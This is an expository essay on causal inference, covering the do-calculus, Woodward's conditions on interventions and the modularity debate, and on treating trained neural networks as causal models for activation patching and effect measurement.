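*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl 2012) describes the do-calculus, which dates from 1995, as a tool for determining whether the effect of an intervention can be calculated from observational data when the form of the equations is unknown. Its three rules use d-separation to show when one may ignore an observation, treat an intervention as an observation, or ignore an intervention. In the barometer graph, they allow us to replace do(pressure = low) with an observation of low pressure, and to drop do(needle = down) when calculating the probability of a storm. If repeated use of the rules removes every "do", observational data are enough to calculate the effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models*, two independent proofs from 2006 show that the rules can be used to derive every effect that can be expressed in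 ordinary conditional probabilities, although using them requires at least a partial causal model. Pearl notes that no method can identify the effect of a treatment without further assumptions if patients in a trial may ignore their assigned treatment and unmeasured traits may affect both their compliance and their recovery. Someone who can perform every intervention doesn't need the do-calculus, because they can make the change and measure the result.

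### Comparison with Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines

Pearl has acknowledged a debt to Spirtes. Bareinboim and colleagues quote him recalling a 1991 lecture in Uppsala in which Spirtes showed a slide of how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable. Pearl combined that idea with deterministic equations.

The two frameworks give the same predictions for hard interventions if the graph has no loops and the error terms are mutually independent. The structural model then satisfies the causal Markov condition, and replacing an equation gives the same new joint probability as the Manipulation Theorem.

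The frameworks differ in where the probabilities come from. For Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, the probability of a storm given low pressure can be a basic part of the model. For Pearl, it comes from the function h and the distribution of U₃, and many combinations of the two would give the same probability. A structural model therefore contains more information than a graph with probabilities, but it requires researchers to know more. Bareinboim and colleagues think nobody can determine the functions in most practical settings, although it may be possible in fields such as Newtonian physics and molecular biology.

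Single-case counterfactuals depend on this extra information. In the two-coin example, every recovery probability in the table is one half, which does not determine whether the dead patient would have lived. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note from UCLA, states that randomised trials or graphs with probabilities can answer questions about interventions, but that counterfactuals require structural equations or at least some knowledge of their properties.

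The frameworks can disagree about whether one variable causes another. In the second two-coin model, the treatment helps half the patients and harms the other half. Pearl's graph has an arrow from treatment to outcome because the treatment appears in the outcome's equation. Under Spirtes's definition of a direct cause, there should be no arrow if treatment and outcome are the only variables, because the probability of recovery is one half with or without treatment. Adding the second coin as a variable removes the disagreement, because the treatment lowers the probability of recovery from one to zero for patients for whom that coin landed tails.

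### Why studies of networks use Pearl's form

The functions in structural equations are hard to find in medicine, but researchers know them for a trained neural network, so they can write the whole network as a set of structural equations without guessing. The input takes the place of the error terms, because it comes from outside the network and fixes every activation. If a language model picks its next word at random, the random draw is another background variable, which researchers can record and reuse.

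Probabilities attached to a graph would add little to this description, because each activation has a single value with probability 1 given its parents. Researchers already know the connections between a network's units, so they also have little use here for the search methods of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, which are for discovering an unknown graph.

Counterfactuals are also much easier to compute for a network than for a patient. The researcher already has the input, so there are no error terms to infer. Overwriting an activation replaces one equation, and rerunning the network on the same input carries out the last step. The output of 101 from the adding network B was such a counterfactual, since the same run would have produced it if the first unit had been 100. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem is no obstacle here, because it concerns what people can infer when they do not know the functions.

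Probabilities come back in when researchers summarise many runs. If they report that changing a unit alters the output on 80% of inputs, the inputs they chose serve as the distribution over the error terms. A different set might give a different percentage, even though the network's equations are the same.

Pearl's form also suits the algorithms that researchers propose as descriptions of networks. The algorithm proposed for the adding network has two exact rules, S = a + b and output = S + c, which are also structural equations. A researcher can therefore set S in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the two outputs for the same input.

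## What counts as an intervention, and whether the account is circular

Pearl represents an intervention in a model by replacing the equation for one variable and keeping the others. In a real experiment, the action may change more than the intended variable. A theory that defines causes by interventions therefore needs to say which actions count as interventions, without assuming what the experiment is meant to test.

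### A drug that does nothing

Suppose a doctor tosses a coin for each patient and gives a useless drug to those whose coin lands heads. Being given the drug makes these patients expect to get better, and that expectation, rather than the drug's action, makes them recover more often than the others. The doctor acts freely, and the coin ensures that the treated patients are no healthier than the rest at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar placebo case against Menzies and Price, because the drug is still correlated with recovery when the doctor gives it freely and the act has no common cause with recovery.

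Doctors can avoid the problem by giving the other patients a dummy pill that looks the same. Both groups then expect the same benefit, so a difference in recovery has to come from the drug.

### Woodward's four conditions

Woodward's theory of 2003 rules out such cases by placing conditions on the event that changes the suspected cause. Let X be whether a patient takes the drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and I the doctor's act of giving it. I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

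1. I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on its earlier causes.
2. I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves every other cause of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The first condition fails if patients decide for themselves whether to swallow the drug. The second fails in the placebo case. The third fails when someone watches the air pressure and moves a barometer's needle to match. The fourth fails if the ward that receives the drug also receives extra nurses. X causes Y if some intervention that meets all four conditions would change Y.

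When Pearl replaces the equation for X, all the other equations must stay the same, including any that connects X to Y. Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, sees a risk of circularity. To know that the doctor had intervened on the drug in Pearl's sense, we would need to know that its effect on recovery was intact, but the trial was supposed to find out whether the drug had any such effect. Woodward's four conditions don't mention the effect of X on Y, but they do mention Y, so the same act can be an intervention with respect to one outcome and not another. Without dummy pills, patients' expectations may affect their recovery but do not alter the drug's concentration in the blood, so giving the drug may be an intervention with respect to concentration but not recovery.

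Pearl and Woodward also measure effects differently. If Y = aX + U, Pearl's causal effect of setting X to x is the distribution of ax + U, which includes the contribution of U. Woodward compares the values of Y at two settings, x and x′, and the difference is a(x − x′), because U cancels. In other systems the difference may depend on U. If Y = XU, for example, it is U(x − x′), so a claim about the size of the effect must specify the background circumstances.

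### Interventions that nobody could carry out

In Pearl's method, we stipulate a new value for X and calculate what follows, without having to explain how X came to have that value. Woodward's conditions, however, describe an event I, which raises the question of whether such an event has to be possible.

Requiring interventions to be physically possible would be too strict. Moving the moon might take another massive object, whose own gravity would also pull on the tides, so perhaps no physical process could meet the second condition. Woodward still counts this intervention as possible, because we can calculate from Newton's theory what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed. His test is roughly whether we can use a well-supported theory to describe the change coherently and work out its effects.

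Other cases fail even this test. Suppose a variable has the values "lizard" and "kitten", and an equation makes lizards cold-blooded and kittens warm-blooded. On paper, we can switch the variable from lizard to kitten and the blood changes too, so being a kitten would cause warm blood. But we have no coherent idea of how a lizard could be turned into a kitten. Someone who requires interventions to be possible will reject this causal claim and look for one about genes or biochemical pathways, which people could alter. Some statisticians, including Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, have objected on similar grounds to treating attributes as causes if nobody could manipulate them even in principle. Race and gender are among the proposed examples, though both are much more contentious than the lizard and kitten case.

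If interventions need only be stipulated, the account implies causation wherever a law connects two quantities. For example, the spins of two entangled particles obey a conservation law, so on paper we can set one and calculate the other. But physics appears to rule out using one spin to control the other, and according to Woodward most physicists deny that either causes the other. If interventions must be possible, the account implies that neither does, although Woodward admits that his notion of possibility is not very clear. Pearl seems to rely on a similar requirement when he writes that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Nothing would be left outside the model to intervene, but we could still replace an equation on paper.

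### Hard and soft interventions

Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish "structural" interventions from "parametric" ones. In both, an outside variable with no causes of its own acts directly on X and on nothing else. In a structural intervention, that variable alone determines the probabilities of X. Structural interventions include hard interventions and the doctor's coin, which gives different patients different treatments but stops age and health from affecting treatment. A parametric intervention, such as the tax on cigarettes, is a soft intervention that keeps every arrow into X.

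Their example of a soft intervention is adding $10,000 a year to people's incomes. Education and family background still affect how much each person has. The new income also depends on the old mechanism, because calculating it requires knowing what the person would have earned anyway. Some soft interventions remove this dependence. For example, a law that set everyone's pay by years of schooling would keep the arrow from education to income, but the new income would no longer depend on the old mechanism.

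Soft interventions violate Woodward's first condition, but they can still reveal causes. If a randomly chosen group receives the extra $10,000, the money can affect health only by raising income, and the group becomes healthier than everyone else, then income affects health. The comparison has to be between people who received the money and people who did not, because comparing rich people with poor people would include the influence of family background, which a hard intervention would have removed.

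Sometimes only a soft intervention is acceptable or possible. Assigning people incomes too low to live on would be unethical. The philosopher John Campbell argues that nobody can perform a hard intervention on a mental state, because a person's new belief will still depend on earlier beliefs and experiences.

Soft interventions can also be more informative. If A and B both affect C, setting C deletes both arrows and hides that they existed, while a soft intervention on C preserves them. Suppose researchers want to find the causal graph of N variables without knowing in advance which are causes and which are effects. If they can intervene on only one variable per experiment, they may need N − 1 experiments with either kind of intervention. If they can intervene on several at once, Eberhardt and Scheines report that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough with structural interventions (four for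 eight variables), and a single experiment is enough with parametric, or soft, ones.

These figures assume the causal Markov and faithfulness conditions, no unmeasured common causes, and enough data to ignore sampling error. The single experiment needs more independence tests, and therefore larger samples. If there are unmeasured common causes, soft interventions sometimes cannot determine the graph at all.

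### The circularity objection

An obvious objection to any manipulation theory is that it is circular, because manipulating X means causing X to change. Woodward concedes that the objection is stronger than his critics have made it, because his four conditions on interventions add several more causal requirements.

The account also leads to a regress. In the drug trial, the second condition depends on whether patients' expectations affect recovery. According to the theory, they do if some intervention on expectations would change recovery. That intervention must also meet four conditions, which depend on still more causal facts, and so on. Michael Baumgartner raised an objection of this kind in 2009. Sometimes the circle is very small. Eberhardt and Scheines note that it is hard to explain what it means for an intervention to influence only its target without using the notion of direct causation,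 which Woodward defines in terms of interventions.

Woodward replies that the circularity is not vicious. To decide whether I is an intervention on the drug with respect to recovery, we need to know about the coin, the patients' expectations and the nurses, but we don't need to know whether the drug works. If we did, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn about causes from experiments.

Woodward also argues that a circular account can still have content, because his own account conflicts with rival accounts. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the failure is a cause on Woodward's account, since watering would have changed the outcome. On the process theories of Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, a cause must be connected to its effect by a continuous process that transfers energy, momentum or some other conserved quantity. No such process runs from the gardener's inaction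 to the plant, so omissions do not count as causes on these theories. Gravity would not count as a cause either if it acted instantaneously across empty space, but it would on Woodward's account.

Cartwright objects that this makes the account "monolithic", since one criterion overrides all others, such as contact or the transfer of energy. Woodward accepts the description but says she has no uncontroversial case where the other criteria work better. The gardener example does seem to support him, since most people would blame the gardener for the plant's death.

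The first reply works for one causal relation at a time. A researcher who doubts that expectations affect recovery can test this in a separate trial, using facts that are not in dispute there. But the reply does not stop the regress. Woodward offers a set of constraints that all the causal claims about a system must satisfy together, and he does not claim to reduce causation to anything else. The conflict over omissions shows that these constraints have consequences, but more than one causal graph of a system might still satisfy them.

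The reply also requires that a suitable intervention exist for each causal relation. In *Direct Cause*, Eberhardt gives an example where no intervention meets the usual standard, and argues that every repair gives up something that makes the account appealing. In *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (2013), he describes two models that make the same predictions for every possible experiment on three measured variables, x, y and z. An experiment that also set two unmeasured variables could show that x is a direct cause of z. Even unlimited experiments may therefore fail to determine the causal graph if researchers have left out relevant variables.

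### The dispute over modularity

Pearl and Woodward both require every equation in a model to be autonomous, a requirement philosophers call modularity. Daniel Hausman and Woodward defended it in papers published in 1999 and 2004. Cartwright argued against it in *Modularity: It Can—and Generally Does—Fail* (2001) and again in 2002.

The argument for modularity is that two equations describe distinct mechanisms only if one could fail while the other still held. Without modularity, setting X might also change the rule for Y, so there may be no useful answer to what would happen to Y if someone set X.

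The objection is that mechanisms often share parts. In a gearbox, the thickness of the oil may affect both how the first gear drives the second and how the second drives the third. Changing the oil to alter one relation would therefore alter the other. A defender can answer that someone could disconnect the first gear and turn the second by hand, leaving its relation to the third intact. But this depends on how the gearbox is built, and there might be no equivalent in a living cell.

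This dispute is partly about what "possible" means. If stipulated interventions are enough, every set of equations is modular, because we can always replace one equation and keep the rest. If interventions must be possible in a stronger sense, modularity is a factual claim about a particular system and may be false.

Hausman and Woodward also used modularity to support the causal Markov condition. Suppose X does not cause Y, and we look only at cases where the parents of X have the same values. Any remaining variation in X must come from influences on X alone, which act like interventions. If Y still varied with X, X would cause Y after all. Cartwright denies that modularity and the causal Markov condition are linked. The argument's weak point is the assumption that the remaining variation comes from influences on X alone. A machine might, by pure chance, make either both of two products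 or neither. The products are correlated even when we know the machine is on, which violates the causal Markov condition, yet someone could destroy one product without affecting the other. As with Salmon's billiard balls, a defender can suppose that a hidden variable determines what the machine does, but that is an extra assumption.

### Whether an experiment can refute a causal model

Even in a modular system, researchers have to decide which action in the world corresponds to which intervention in the model. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how easily this decision can protect a model from refutation. They imagine a conversation about two correlated quantities, A and B, each with an average of 0. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A as it was. Omar does something that makes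 B equal to 5 and A equal to 1 in every case. Sofia tells him that he has intervened on A as well. When he tries again and A does not change, she says her model was right.

Her prediction could not have failed, because she counted an action as an intervention on B only if it did not affect A. Someone whose model had B causing A could defend that model in the same way. With the variances and covariance in the example, the model predicts that A will average 2.5 when someone sets B to 5. If A still averaged 0, they could say that Omar had interfered with the rule for A.

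Jørgensen and colleagues turn Sofia's standard into a general rule. An action counts as an intervention if it gives the chosen variables the intended probabilities given their parents, leaves the corresponding probabilities of all other variables unchanged, and creates no dependences that the causal graph rules out. These conditions fix every factor in the product formula, so an action meets the rule only if it produces exactly the probabilities that the model predicts. Every model that fits the undisturbed data therefore passes every test, whichever way its arrows point.

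They then ask whether a better rule exists. Any sensible rule should require an action to give the chosen variables the right probabilities. The table lists four more requirements that seem natural, with one way of giving up each.

| Requirement | One way to give it up | What can then refute a model |
|---|---|---|
| An action that produces what the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention | Count only interventions that cut variables off from their parents | An action that cuts one variable off from its parents and changes how another depends on its own |
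| An action does not count as two interventions with different predictions | Count an action as an intervention on a variable even if it also changes the rules for others | An action that changes the rules for several variables at once |
| Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions are in the model | Rank the interventions and also count the first that sets its own variables correctly | An action for which that intervention predicts the wrong result |
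| An action that creates dependences the graph rules out is not an intervention | Ignore such dependences | An action that creates one, but only if the graph has arrows missing |

No rule can meet all four conditions and still allow a model to fail. Suppose an action counts as an intervention d. The action creates no forbidden dependences, so by changing enough rules in the model we can construct an intervention b that predicts exactly what happened. If we add b to the model, the action counts as b because it matches b's prediction, and it still counts as d because adding b doesn't change whether it does. Since the action cannot count as two interventions with different predictions, d must also have predicted what happened. The result of any action that counts as an intervention will therefore match the model's prediction.

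An example about cholesterol shows what researchers gain by giving up a requirement. In an invented population, each unit of LDL cholesterol raises a measure of heart disease by 2, and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. The two vary independently and by equal amounts, so people with one more unit of total cholesterol average 0.5 more heart disease. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease therefore predicts that raising the total by one unit will add 0.5, but an action that raises only LDL by one unit adds 2. Under Sofia's standard, this result doesn't count against the model, because the action must also have changed the rule for heart disease. If we give up either of the first two requirements in the table, the action can count as an intervention on total cholesterol alone, and the result refutes the model. Rejecting the model is the better verdict, since the effect of raising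 total cholesterol depends on which kind rises.

But giving up the second requirement can also lead us to reject a correct model. If a doctor gives patients two drugs at once, this counts as an intervention on the first drug, and the model's prediction for the first drug alone will probably not match the result. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a set of actions that refutes a model with the arrow in the original direction and supports one with the arrow reversed.

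They suggest counting only the simplest action that brings about the intended change. In a study of smoking, participants who took up both smoking and exercise would not count, because taking up smoking alone is simpler. This means dropping the first two requirements and finding a measure of simplicity that does not come from the model. Whether the model is right can then depend on the measure chosen. Suppose three places lie to the left, two with a reward and one with a penalty, and a model predicts that going left brings a reward two times out of three. The model is right if the simplest way to go left is to choose one of the three places at random, but wrong if it is to walk to the nearest place, which has the penalty.

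The proof challenges a common view that experiments can refute claims about interventions and that only counterfactuals escape testing. Randomised trials are still useful, because doctors usually decide what counts as an intervention from how they carry it out, before they see the result. They trust a trial because a coin assigned the treatments and the dummy pills looked real. They would not count an action done in some other way, even if it produced the predicted probabilities, so in effect they give up the first requirement. Their trials can then refute a model, but only by relying on causal knowledge about coins and pills. Woodward's reply relies on the same kind of knowledge.

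Jørgensen and colleagues accept that intuition can sometimes supply this knowledge, but doubt that it can when the variables are abstract summaries of something more detailed, such as the pixels of an image. Researchers could justify an intervention on a summary by describing it as an intervention in a more detailed model, but the detailed model would need the same justification. Jørgensen and colleagues regard artificial neural networks as an exception, because what counts as an intervention on an activation seems unambiguous.

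## A trained network as a causal model

Researchers can intervene on an activation in a neural network with a line of code that overwrites one number. To interpret the result, they need a causal model of the network, which they can write down directly from the program that runs it.

### Variables, rules and parents

Geiger and colleagues define a deterministic causal model as a list of variables, the possible values of each, and a function that determines each variable's value from the values of the others. The definition doesn't include probabilities. A solution is a set of values that satisfies every function, and a model without loops has exactly one.

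To translate a network into a causal model, we make every activation a variable, including each input and output number. The function for each activation is how the network computes it from the previous layer. The adding network B, for example, has seven variables: the inputs a, b and c, the three units, and the output. When the inputs are 1, 3 and 5, the solution has the units at 8, 1 and 4 and the output at 9.

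The input variables have no causes inside the model. Geiger and colleagues give each one an arbitrary constant value, such as zero, and then overwrite it, so running a network on an input is a hard intervention. In one of their examples, two numbers represent each shape, and they show the network a square by setting two input variables to −0.812 and 0.456. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) instead treats the input as a background variable drawn from a distribution, which is convenient for averaging over many runs. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) gives an early proof that structural equations can describe a layered network, and the proof assumes that each input variable has its own independent source of noise. This assumption is unrealistic for photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but it does not matter if the researcher sets the whole input.

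The causal graph follows from the functions. Y is a parent of X if, in some setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes the value that X's function gives. In symbols, there must be values y and y′ of Y, and a setting z of the rest, for which

F_X(y, z) ≠ F_X(y′, z).

By this test, the third unit of network B is not a parent of the output, because the connection between them has weight 0. A wiring diagram would still show that connection.

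Because of the word "some" in this definition, an arrow does not mean that the connection made a difference on a particular input. Suppose a unit computes Y − Z and turns negative results into zero. If Y is 1 and Z is 10, raising Y to 2 leaves the unit at zero. Y is still a parent, because the same change would raise the unit from 1 to 2 if Z were 0.

It also follows that one intervention without an effect cannot rule out a causal relation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy system in which x normally equals the input u, and y is x plus a backup term. The backup is 0 if x equals u, and u otherwise. If u is 2, y is normally 2, and it stays 2 when someone sets x to 0. A researcher who tried only zero would conclude that x does nothing, but setting x to 5 makes y equal to 7.

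### Transformers and generated text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token position at each layer. McGrath and colleagues treat these lists as variables. If z(l, t) is the list at layer l and position t, its rule is

z(l, t) = z(l − 1, t) + attention(l, t) + MLP(l, t).

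The attention term depends on the previous layer's lists at position t and all earlier positions. The MLP term comes from a small multilayer perceptron, the simple kind of network described above, and uses only information at position t. The last layer's list at the final position determines the scores for the next token.

Nothing in these rules depends on a later position, so the graph has no loops and no arrows from later tokens to earlier ones. One prompt in the study asks which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner plays, and ends with "the sport of". Changing an activation at "Wagner" can affect activations at "of", but not the reverse. The network has 32 layers, so a prompt of ten tokens would give 320 of these lists.

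The parents again depend on which variables we include. If we use the lists z, the output has only one parent, the last list at the final position. That list is a running total of what all the layers have added. If we leave out the totals and use the attention and MLP terms as variables instead, every layer's terms at the final position become parents of the output. Both graphs describe the network correctly.

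To generate a longer text, the model has to run repeatedly. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write each step as three rules:

1. The network calculates the probabilities of the next token from the text so far.
2. A sampler picks a token, using these probabilities and some random noise.
3. The program adds the token to the text, which becomes the input to the next step.

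Each generation step has its own variables, so the graph still has no loops. But an intervention on an activation at one step may change that step's token, which may affect all the text that follows. To measure the effect on a later step that does not pass through the tokens between, researchers have to hold those tokens fixed.

Counterfactuals about generated text also require the noise that the sampler used. In an invented example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the sampler draws new noise, the model may continue with something unrelated. With the original noise, it writes that purple is the colour of lavender. Chatzi and colleagues recover the noise by storing the state of the random number generator at every step. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes recording the noise values and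 replaying them after a change to the input. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer possible values of the noise from the finished text.

We need to know how the sampler uses the noise as well as what the noise was. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an intervention would change these to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. One sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths, in alphabetical order, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number. If the number is 0.65, it picks B originally and C after the intervention. Another sampler, the Gumbel-max method used in all three of these works, adds separate noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the largest total. If it originally picked B, it will pick B again with the same noise, because the intervention raises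 the logarithms for B and C by the same amount and lowers the one for A. As in the two-coin example, the samplers differ only in their counterfactuals. Each token has the same probability under both, so nobody could tell them apart by counting tokens before or after the intervention.

### Which assumptions hold

McGrath and colleagues write that for a network, "we know the causal model with complete certainty", down to each weight. Such certainty requires access to the weights, which outsiders don't have for many commercial models. Rounding in hardware can also make repeated runs differ slightly, although this rarely matters for the questions discussed here.

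Researchers can also set any activation to any value, so there is no question of whether an intervention is possible, as there was with turning a lizard into a kitten. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example in which one activation is −0.34 and the output is −1.2, which counts as "false". Overwriting the activation with 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which counts as "true". The researcher can choose the new value after looking at the input, because the comparison is between two runs on the same input. Choosing it this way would spoil a comparison between different inputs, like matching a barometer's needle to the air pressure.

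Setting a neuron to some values creates combinations of activations that no input would produce. To avoid this, Bleher's *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) lowers a neuron's activation by changing the input, then records which other neurons change with it. In a small hand-built network, this method finds links in both directions between neurons in the first layer and a neuron in a later one. Bleher calls the links causal, but a later neuron cannot affect an earlier one in this network. The method can't separate the neuron's effects from the input's other effects, just as lowering a barometer's needle by lowering the air pressure can't show what the needle itself affects.

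When researchers overwrite an activation directly, the software keeps every other rule the same, as the definition of an intervention in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) requires. The dispute about gearboxes with shared oil therefore does not arise. Later activations may change, and may even compensate for the overwritten one, but they still follow their old rules. Editing a weight, by contrast, changes the rules for many variables at once, because a transformer uses the same weights at every token position. Ravfogel and colleagues found that interventions aimed at one behaviour, including edits to a small part of the weights, could also change unrelated text.

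In an ordinary network, the input and any intervention fully determine each activation, so no hidden cause acts during a run. If a network uses random noise internally, as many image generators do, its causal model needs an extra variable for each source of noise. A researcher who models only some of the activations may leave out a common cause of two of them, but overwriting one of the two still stops that cause from affecting it.

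The causal Markov condition holds trivially in the full model, because an activation's parents fix its value and nothing else helps predict it. The faithfulness condition often fails for the same reason. In network B, the inputs fix both the first unit and the output, so they are independent given the inputs. The PC algorithm would therefore delete the line between the first unit and the output, although the first unit is a cause of the output.

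Cancellation can also violate the faithfulness condition, as in McGrath and colleagues' example of a component that erases another's contribution. The measure-zero argument is less reassuring here than for randomly chosen weights, because training adjusts all the weights together. But researchers need the condition only to infer arrows from independences in data. In a network, they can read the arrows from the rules and hold the erasing component fixed.

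### What is left to test

A complete list of a network's rules does not yet explain what causes what in it, even if researchers can also carry out every intervention. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, use the name "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that phrases such as "next-token prediction" or "matrix multiplication" settle questions about a model's mechanisms.

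Intervening on neurons one at a time to see which others they can affect does not help much either. Bleher points out that this only reproduces the network's architecture, since each neuron affects all the neurons downstream of it. Exceptions such as the third unit of network B are rare, because training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero unless someone designs it to.

The remaining question is whether a simpler description of the network is true. Researchers may claim that a few components account for most of its performance on a task, or that it carries out a particular algorithm. Either claim implies certain results under intervention, which may conflict with the network's rules. The rules of network B, for example, contradict the claim that it first adds a and b and then adds c. When a network has billions of weights, researchers have to run it to check such claims.

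These experiments are calculations from known rules, so the uncertainty comes from inputs that nobody has tried. McGrath and colleagues tested their network on 1,209 prompts, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Claims about the network's general behavior, unlike claims about a single run, therefore depend on a sample.

### One network, not its training or the world

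The result of an intervention on an activation applies only to the trained network and inputs tested. A network of the same design trained from different random starting weights may work differently.

The result also doesn't explain why training produced the network. In a causal model of a run, the weights are fixed and the training data do not appear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys research on training separately from research on finished networks. To learn what caused a particular weight, one might remove some documents from the training data and retrain the network.

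This distinction matters when explaining why networks compensate after an ablation. Earlier researchers had suggested that networks learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. No intervention on a finished network's activations could test this. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a network trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as a necessary cause. Bleher similarly compared trained networks with networks whose weights were still random. The patterns of dependence between neurons were about the same size in both, so the size of these patterns was not evidence that the networks had learned them.

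These results also do not establish causal relations in the world that a text describes. Suppose a language model continues "The streets were wet because it had" with "rained", and overwriting the activations at "wet" changes this prediction. Then the word "wet" was a cause of the model's output "rained", although in the world rain makes streets wet. The arrows in the network follow the order of the words. McGrath and colleagues say explicitly that treating a network as a causal model does not answer whether the network also contains a causal model of the weather.

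## Measuring what one component of a network contributes

A birth-control pill may cause blood clots, but pregnancy can cause them too, and the pill prevents pregnancies. The pill's overall effect on clots therefore depends on how many of the women taking it would otherwise have become pregnant. To measure the pill's direct effect, a doctor has to separate it from the effect of preventing pregnancy. Neural network researchers face a similar problem. An input affects the output through thousands of components at once, and the researchers want to know how much of the effect passes through one of them.

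### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) defines three kinds of effect, using the pill as an example. Suppose X affects Y both directly and through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, and X changes from an old value to a new one.

- The total effect is the change in Y when X changes and the mediator changes with it.
- The natural direct effect is the change in Y when X changes but the mediator keeps the value it had under the old X.
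- The natural indirect effect is the change in Y when X keeps its old value but the mediator takes the value it would have had under the new X.

In a discrimination lawsuit, the court wants to know the direct effect of an applicant's sex on hiring. It asks whether the employer would have decided differently if the applicant's sex had been different and the qualifications the same.

In a network, X is the input and the mediator is an activation. We measure the natural indirect effect by activation patching, in which we run the network on the base input, replace the activation with the one from the source input, and see how the output changes. To measure the natural direct effect, we run the network on the source input and replace the activation with the one from the base input.

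An example network has one activation, h = x, and the output y = h × x. The base input is 1 and the source input is 3.

| Run | x | h | y | Change from base run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Source run (total effect) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Source input, base activation (direct effect) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Base input, source activation (indirect effect) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 4, half of the total effect. The other 4 appears only when x and h rise together, so neither effect includes it. If the output were h + x, the two effects would add up to the total effect of 4.

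Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. To find the reverse indirect effect, we keep x at 3 and patch in h = 1, which lowers y from 9 to 3. This effect is −6, so the total effect is 2 − (−6) = 8. Thus h accounts for 2 of the 8 if we patch into the run on 1, but for 6 of the 8 if we patch into the run on 3. It means little to say that h contributes a quarter of the effect without also saying which run was the base. If x instead moves from 0 to 2, the total effect is 4, even though the direct and indirect effects are both zero.

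Peña (2023), in *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects*, objects that the natural indirect effect leaves the direct path active. Because x keeps its old value, and that value still multiplies h, the answer depends on which value of x we take as the reference. Peña concludes that the existing measures suit some cases and not others.

According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Sander Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, and Pearl later adopted their definition under the new name. Robins and Greenland saw that measuring it would mean testing the same patients with and without the treatment. Researchers can run the same network under both conditions, so they can measure these effects exactly.

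### What to put in place of an activation

An ablation replaces an activation with a value meant to be uninformative, and different choices of this value can give very different results. Suppose the network above receives the inputs 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so that h averages 2. On the input 3, the output is normally 9.

| Replacement for h | Output | Fall | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
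| Zero | 0 | 9 | What would the output be if h contributed nothing at all? |
| Average (2) | 6 | 3 | How much does the output depend on h being higher than usual? |
| Activation from the input 1 | 3 | 6 | How much of the difference between these two inputs passes through h? |

Replacing an activation with zero makes sense if zero represents the absence of a signal, but it often doesn't. If an activation varies between 9 and 11 on every input, training will have adjusted the later weights for values near 10, and a zero will disrupt the later layers more than any real input would. Using the activation's average instead avoids this problem, but the average can also be a value that no input produces. For example, if an activation is always either 1 or −1, its average may be 0. The average also depends on the inputs used to calculate it.

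Patching in an activation from another input at least uses a value the network really produces, and a well-chosen pair of inputs lets researchers ask a precise question. But patching can't detect anything the two inputs have in common. For example, "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" could both continue with a pronoun. Patching between them can show which components favour "he" over "she", but not which ones make a pronoun likely.

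Researchers often rescale results to compare them across prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* defines a recovery score as the change a patch produces divided by the total effect. Patching h = 3 into the run on 1 gives (3 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 0.25. The score is cut off at 0 and 1, so a component that pushes the output the wrong way scores the same as one that does nothing. By the paper's formula, estimating an average score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 randomly drawn tests. This holds only if the researcher sets the number of tests in advance instead of stopping when the result looks good.

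### Patching a single path

Patching a component affects every later component that uses it. Path patching changes its value for only one of them. Pearl defines this kind of effect using a graph where X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. To measure the effect along X → Z → W → Y alone, we compute Z from the new X, then W from the new Z and the old X, then Y from the new W and the old Z. Suppose Z = X, W = Z + X and Y = Z × W. Moving X from 1 to 3 raises Y from 2 to 18, but along this one path Y rises only to 4. W receives the value 3 for Z while Y receives 1, so this is not a hard intervention on Z. Pearl notes that nobody can calculate this path's effect from observational data, even if the graph has no loops and the error terms are independent. In a neural network, however, researchers can store the activations from both runs and feed each component whichever value they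 want.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

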